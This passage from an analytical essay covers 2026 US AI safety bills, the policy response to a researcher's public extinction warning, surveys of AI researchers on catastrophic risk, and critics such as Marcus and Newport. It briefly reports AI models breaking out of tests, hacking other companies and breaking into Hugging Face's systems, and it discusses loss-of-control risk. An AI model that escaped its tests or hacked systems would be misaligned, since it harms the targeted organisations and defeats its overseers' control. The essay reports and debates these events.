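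The statement may have had some effect on legislation. In November three members of the House published an outline of a bill, the SAFE AI Act. A later, fuller draft would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models become more capable. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call it the first bill to tackle pacing directly. The bill came four months after 1,200 employees had asked for a way to do that, and the idea had little support in Congress before then. The evidence is circumstantial, but the match between request and proposed law is closer than any other in these five cases.

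### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that 11 had got through committee but none had reached a vote of the full House. None of the main bills on the most advanced AI was law by early December.

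| Bill | Stage | What it would do | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Draft, June 2026 | Require safety plans, incident reports and outside audits; override state laws on AI development for three years | Also covers workforce training, AI literacy and data on jobs |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced July 2026 | Make developers able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems | Aimed at catastrophic harm |
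| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 2026, later revised | Have independent bodies assess models; let the government block dangerous ones | Aimed at catastrophic risk |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced by early December 2026 | Require approval before a company releases an advanced model | Its sponsor planned a separate bill on jobs and the economy |
| SAFE AI Act | Draft, late 2026 | Put government evaluators inside companies; set safety standards; limit the pace of development | Developers liable when their models unexpectedly harm others |

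The 269-page June draft was the broadest. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that it covered topics from AI literacy to international standards. When Obernolte and Trahan introduced a bill seven weeks later, they kept mostly the part about the most advanced models. Supporters of the distraction hypothesis could reasonably cite this as evidence, since the bill carried forward provisions on catastrophic risk but not workforce training. But legislators often split large drafts into pieces that might pass, and the sections on training and data would have done little to protect people from deepfakes or biased algorithms.

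The plan to override state laws was a more serious threat to action on current harms. The draft would have cancelled any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Some commentators thought this meant only the laws on catastrophic risk in California, New York and Illinois, but Bullock doubted that a court would read it so narrowly, and child safety campaigners opposed the draft. A bill written to prevent catastrophe might therefore have removed some protections against existing harms in exchange for Republican support. By December, all three leading proposals (FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE) left stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues consider a remarkable shift.

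In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, the sponsors gave various reasons for acting, but none gave a date for superintelligence. Jacobs talked about models that break out of tests and hack other companies. Don Beyer mentioned recent incidents and experts' warnings. Celeste Maloy, the only Republican of the three, said companies should show they have done their homework.

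Senator Adam Schiff, who wrote the MONITOR Act, came closest to repeating an imminence claim. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, published five days after Coxon resigned, Schiff (2026) asked whether Congress was asleep "as we hurtle towards AGI". His alarm about AGI evidently hadn't displaced his other concerns. In the same short piece, he said that no discussion of regulation was complete without jobs, taxes and energy costs, and he warned against rules that lock in monopolies and against falling behind China.

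### What Coxon's resignation changed

One bill was reportedly a response to a warning. Two days after Coxon resigned, people familiar with the negotiations said that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a safety bill motivated largely by his resignation. LaCasse adds in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that the senators hoped to introduce it the following week. Cruz's involvement was striking because a year earlier he had been preparing a bill to let AI companies apply for exemptions from regulations.

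Three senators are unlikely to have conceived and negotiated a bill in two days, so the resignation probably sped up something they had already been discussing. OpenAI was also lobbying Congress that week to pass safety rules. Nearly three months later, the bill was not among the three bills that Hashim and colleagues considered serious.

Other politicians used the resignation to promote measures they already supported. Representative Ted Lieu repeated his call for kill switches, having introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Hawley was also planning to investigate OpenAI, but because of the Hugging Face incident rather than the resignation.

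Coxon's resignation on 8 September can't have affected the California legislature's votes on two new laws on independent checks of AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom announced the laws the next day, but the legislature's session had ended on 31 August.

The White House resisted at first. Sacks told CBS News that the alarm was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). But by early December, a White House body called the SI Force had given the leading developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues describe the administration's approach by then as, in effect, a licensing system. The warnings may have contributed to this change, but so may the incidents, and the administration had started restricting models in June, long before Coxon spoke.

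The congressional elections in November may affect the bills more than any warning does. Democrats will control Congress from January, and they have generally been keener on regulating AI. But sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed before the new Congress begins on 3 January.

### Whether officials believe the dates

Officials seem to take AGI more seriously than they did. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told Congress in 2024 that policy circles tended to treat AGI as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy. By January 2026, Frazier, who had testified to several congressional committees, was complaining instead that members of both parties kept asking him about exaggerated claims, such as that whole occupations were about to disappear. These are two people's impressions, but the shift they suggest is consistent with what Schiff and others have since said in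 public.

The start dates in their bills suggest that they don't fully believe the forecasts, or haven't thought about what the forecasts imply. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. Even if Congress passed it quickly, in June 2027, those parts would start in December 2028. California's register of AI auditors isn't due until 2029. The November 2026 update to *AI 2027* forecast a superhuman AI researcher during 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down, and Amodei thinks his country of geniuses is likely within a year or two if progress continues.

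Such delays happen for ordinary reasons, since an agency has to hire people and write rules before it can enforce anything. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors also made an exception for emergencies by letting the commerce secretary order a halt almost immediately. That power would be useful if the forecasters are right, but officials would have to judge whether a model was dangerous before most of the act's system for testing models existed.

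## How AI researchers and critics respond

Officials and voters who can't judge a forecast for themselves often ask what AI researchers think. In one large survey from 2024, more than half of researchers put at least a 10% chance on AI causing extinction or something nearly as bad. In another from the same year, about 3% named existential risk as their biggest worry. Both results could easily be true of the same people, despite seeming to conflict, because a researcher can see a 10% chance of catastrophe and still worry more about something else.

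### The chance of extinction

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that focuses on existential risk, ran the first survey and published it in 2026. Alexander reports that it covered 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at big AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Of these, 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

The researchers were estimating the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Someone who expects machines to end up running the world while people live in comfort could answer 50% without expecting anyone to die. The standard version of the question, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* quotes from the 2023 round, sets no date, and neither do the pollsters' questions about extinction.

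In 2023 the median answer to that version of the question was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because some people gave very high figures. Researchers' opinions may have hardly changed between the two rounds, even though "over half said at least 10%" sounds like a big increase. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that the share answering 10% or more in 2023 ranged from 38 to 51%, depending on how the question was worded.

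The 2023 round invited about 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 (roughly 14%) took part, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined, and critics complained that the questions took existential risk for granted. The low response rate and the framing of the questions would probably both push the estimates up. People who think the subject is silly are less likely to spend time on a survey about it, and asking for the probability of extinction suggests that it is a serious possibility.

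Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is somewhat reassuring, but nobody knows what the people who ignored the invitation thought. If only a third of all AI researchers would answer 10% or more, the worried researchers would have to be twice as likely as the others to respond for half of the respondents to answer that way. If only a fifth would, they would have to be four times as likely. A twofold difference seems possible and a fourfold difference seems large, so at least a substantial minority of the field probably takes the risk seriously.

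### What worries researchers most

In June and July 2024 a team at University College London emailed the authors of recent AI papers. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed 4,260 responses from people in 92 countries. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" These are some of the categories into which the team sorted the answers, as listed by Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*:

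| Biggest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Superintelligent or sentient AI | 2.0% |
| Disempowerment of humans | 1.0% |

More researchers named hype than existential risk as their biggest worry. But the last four rows could all describe fear of losing control of AI, and together they come to 10.4%, about the same as malicious use in the top row. (The true total may be lower, because one answer could count in up to three categories.) The 3% figure therefore depends a good deal on how the team defined its categories. Some of the answers about malicious use could also concern catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic.

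Respondents had to name a single worry, which is very different from estimating how likely something is. A person who thinks their house has a 10% chance of flooding one day may still worry most about losing their job. Similarly, Jain found that many American voters thought extinction likely but ranked other issues above AI.

O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the AI Impacts survey for its framing, but their own survey has a bigger problem with participation. Their 7.6% response rate counts everyone who started the questionnaire. Only 5.3% of the 99,516 people they invited finished it, and they analysed the answers of 4.3%. A university department that studies the social side of science may also attract respondents who care about social harms, which would bias the results in the opposite direction from AI Impacts'.

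The team suggests that talk of extreme promises and threats may be alienating the public from decisions about AI. A survey of researchers' worries can't test that, but it shows that researchers and the British public largely agree about AI's harms, since both put disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime in their top three. Tech Brew (2025) noted as another limitation that the fieldwork predated reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

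### Hype and scaling

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, surveyed 475 people for a 2025 report. According to Mezha, a Ukrainian technology site, 79% said that public perceptions of AI's abilities were unrealistic, 90% said that this was holding back research, and 74% said that hype was driving research. But *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the chapter of the report led by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, shows that only 36% of respondents, about 170 people, chose to answer the questions on this theme. They were probably the ones who found hype most annoying.

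In the same survey, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Even if they are right, this may not help much in estimating when AGI might arrive, because companies have since changed their approaches, for example by developing reasoning models.

A more recent study found much more pessimistic views. Researchers from the University of Queensland and MIT questioned 272 experts on AI risk, according to the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026). MIT Sloan reports that these experts put catastrophic risks far above the levels that risk managers normally tolerate. But people who specialise in AI risk often chose the subject because they think the risk is large, so the study is weak evidence about the whole field, though it is good evidence of what specialists think.

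### The same AI, different economies

The Forecasting Research Institute approached the disagreement differently. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, questioned academic economists, AI company staff, AI policy researchers, forecasters with excellent records, and the general public. They described three levels of ability that AI might reach by 2030:

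- **Slow progress.** AI does half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate progress.** It does almost all of the freelance software jobs that would take five days.
- **Rapid progress.** It surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and finishes years of research in months or days.

Participants said how likely each level was, then forecast the economy under each one. Their answers show whether two people disagree about how fast AI will improve or about how a given improvement would affect the economy.

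The average economist gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid progress. Yet the median participant in every group expected the American economy to grow by only 2.5% a year, a little above official forecasts. Even with rapid progress, the experts expected growth of around 4%. They thought the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and that AI would cause about half of that fall, or 10 million lost jobs. Dario Amodei, by comparison, has suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years.

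Most of the disagreement among experts was about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less of it was about how quickly AI would improve. An economist may therefore accept a company leader's date for AGI and still not expect society to change very much.

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, funded the study, though the results hardly support the funder's concerns. The results might be too conservative, since few economists have much practice imagining an economy in which machines do research better than people. Participants also answered before much of 2026's progress in AI.

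### Marcus on extinction

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, is one of the best-known critics of AI companies. After Jacob Coxon told the broadcaster Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years, Marcus told readers not to worry about that. But in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) defends Coxon against personal attacks and agrees that people at the companies sincerely believe in the danger. He finds it terrifying that they keep working anyway.

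Marcus has two main objections. The first is that even if a superintelligent machine existed, wanted to take over and couldn't be unplugged, someone would still have to explain how it would kill everyone, and he has never seen a convincing explanation. The second is that ten years of "Doomer" talk has mostly made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because it has repeatedly led investors to put in billions more, while the safety research funded as a result hasn't solved the core problem.

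The first objection works well against Coxon's claim but less well against Paul Christiano's. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, joined its board the day after Coxon resigned. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Humanity could permanently lose control of its future while billions of people stay alive, so Christiano's claim doesn't depend on the step that Marcus says is missing.

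The second objection is hard to test, because investors were also responding to products that worked. Marcus, who wanted regulation for other reasons, may himself have benefited from the warnings, since Coxon had helped to create a large audience for him. Later that September he appeared in PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026), on a day when technology executives met President Trump amid worries about AI escaping control. The following week he told Fox Business that AI would lead to deaths, according to Moriarty's *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (2026).

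Gary Marcus signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause, but not the statement on extinction risk two months later. In CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023), he asked why people who believed in the risk were building the technology at all.

He has also argued that AI isn't coming for anyone's job soon, according to Futurism. The evidence is mixed. Karger and colleagues cite a study that found employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. A Danish study found a similar decline but no link to whether firms had adopted AI. His claim that no one's job is at risk soon is therefore probably too strong, but nobody has shown that AI is causing mass unemployment.

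### Newport on superintelligence

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, thinks OpenAI and Anthropic can't build superintelligence. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) writes that nobody knows how to build it, that it would take many more technical breakthroughs, and that larger language models won't be nearly enough. The companies expect their models to make these breakthroughs, with each model designing a better successor. Newport dismisses this as an idea that futurists have been promoting since the 1960s.

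Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, acknowledges that self-improving AI was an abstract, futuristic notion for most of its history, but thinks it has recently become plausible because AI can now program, do mathematics and research, use tools, and work coherently for long periods. He doesn't claim to know what would follow, and argues that people lack even a clear framework for thinking about it.

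Results since September have made it harder to defend Newport's view that many breakthroughs are still missing. In early December eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, urged a rapid switch to new kinds of encryption (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #197*, 2026). AI models had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet today. These findings, together with AI's solutions to longstanding problems in mathematics, show that systems built on language models can make discoveries that had eluded human experts. The systems aren't superintelligent, and their progress could still stall. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #195* (2026) that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year, but also that they might not. Still, Newport's confidence looks much less reasonable than it would have in 2024.

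He argues separately that belief in superintelligence makes the companies reckless, because people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do on the way. He cites the Hugging Face incident. In his view, OpenAI removed restrictions from its agents and contained them poorly because it was desperate to do well on a hacking test that it saw as a step towards superintelligence.

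This would be a harmful effect of imminence claims on the people who make them, and surveys of the public can't detect it. The effect is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Newport relies partly on conversations with people connected to the companies, and he concedes that OpenAI may also have wanted a good score to impress investors before selling shares to the public.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on slow adoption

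The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2025 essay, "AI as Normal Technology", that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. They say that after a method is invented, companies still have to turn it into useful products, and hospitals, courts and factories have to reorganise their work around those products, which takes a long time however clever the AI is. They also fear that policies designed for superintelligence, such as restricting advanced AI to a few trusted companies, would concentrate power and make society less resilient.

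O'Donovan and colleagues think their survey shows that most AI researchers see AI this way, but it shows that most worry about how people will use AI, which isn't quite the same thing. Karger and colleagues offer better support, since economists who expected AI to improve quickly still forecast a fairly ordinary economy, partly because adoption is slow.

The argument is about how fast AI spreads, so AI's recent achievements in mathematics don't refute it. The best reply is that some uses of AI barely need to spread. An AI company can use a new model in its own research immediately, without waiting for other organizations to adopt it. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, for instance. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) were worried about this kind of use in particular. Attackers don't need their targets to adopt a model either, as was the case when AI models broke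 into Hugging Face's systems.

Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that AI will spread slowly enough through much of the economy for governments to adjust. Their argument is weakest for AI research and hacking, the two areas that people who warn of catastrophe worry about most.

### Short timelines and public warnings

Arguments about warnings like Coxon's often mix up three questions: when transformative AI will arrive, how dangerous it will be, and whether public warnings help. People who agree on one may disagree on the others.

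Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, warned the public about superintelligence even though he did not believe it was close. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible* he guessed that it might take eighty years, longer than most AI researchers expected. He compared the danger to an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, a problem that nobody would say it was too soon to start working on.

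Other people think the danger is near but avoid saying so. According to Coxon, in a post that Marcus reproduces, many executives and senior researchers try to sound sensible to the press but express fear in private. Coxon doesn't name them, and open advocates of this position are hard to find, since people who think short timelines should stay private have a reason not to announce their own. Trippenbach and colleagues come fairly close, because they want to prevent catastrophe but advise campaigners to start with current harms.

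People can also agree on a policy while disagreeing about the danger. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI. Some may fear extinction, but others could want a slowdown for Marcus's or Newport's reasons.

Each disagreement needs different evidence. New AI results are mainly evidence about when transformative AI will arrive, while tests of whether models obey their developers are evidence about how dangerous it will be. Whether warnings help depends on how audiences react to them. A critic who badly misjudged how fast AI would improve could therefore still be right that talking about extinction backfires, and a forecaster with an excellent record could be very bad at persuading people.

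Newport's own reaction illustrates how hard it is to predict the effect of a warning. He thought the claims Anthropic's employees made in September were absurd. But they seemed willing to take such a risk, and this disturbed him so much that he called it his "last straw" and began to advocate intervention against the companies.
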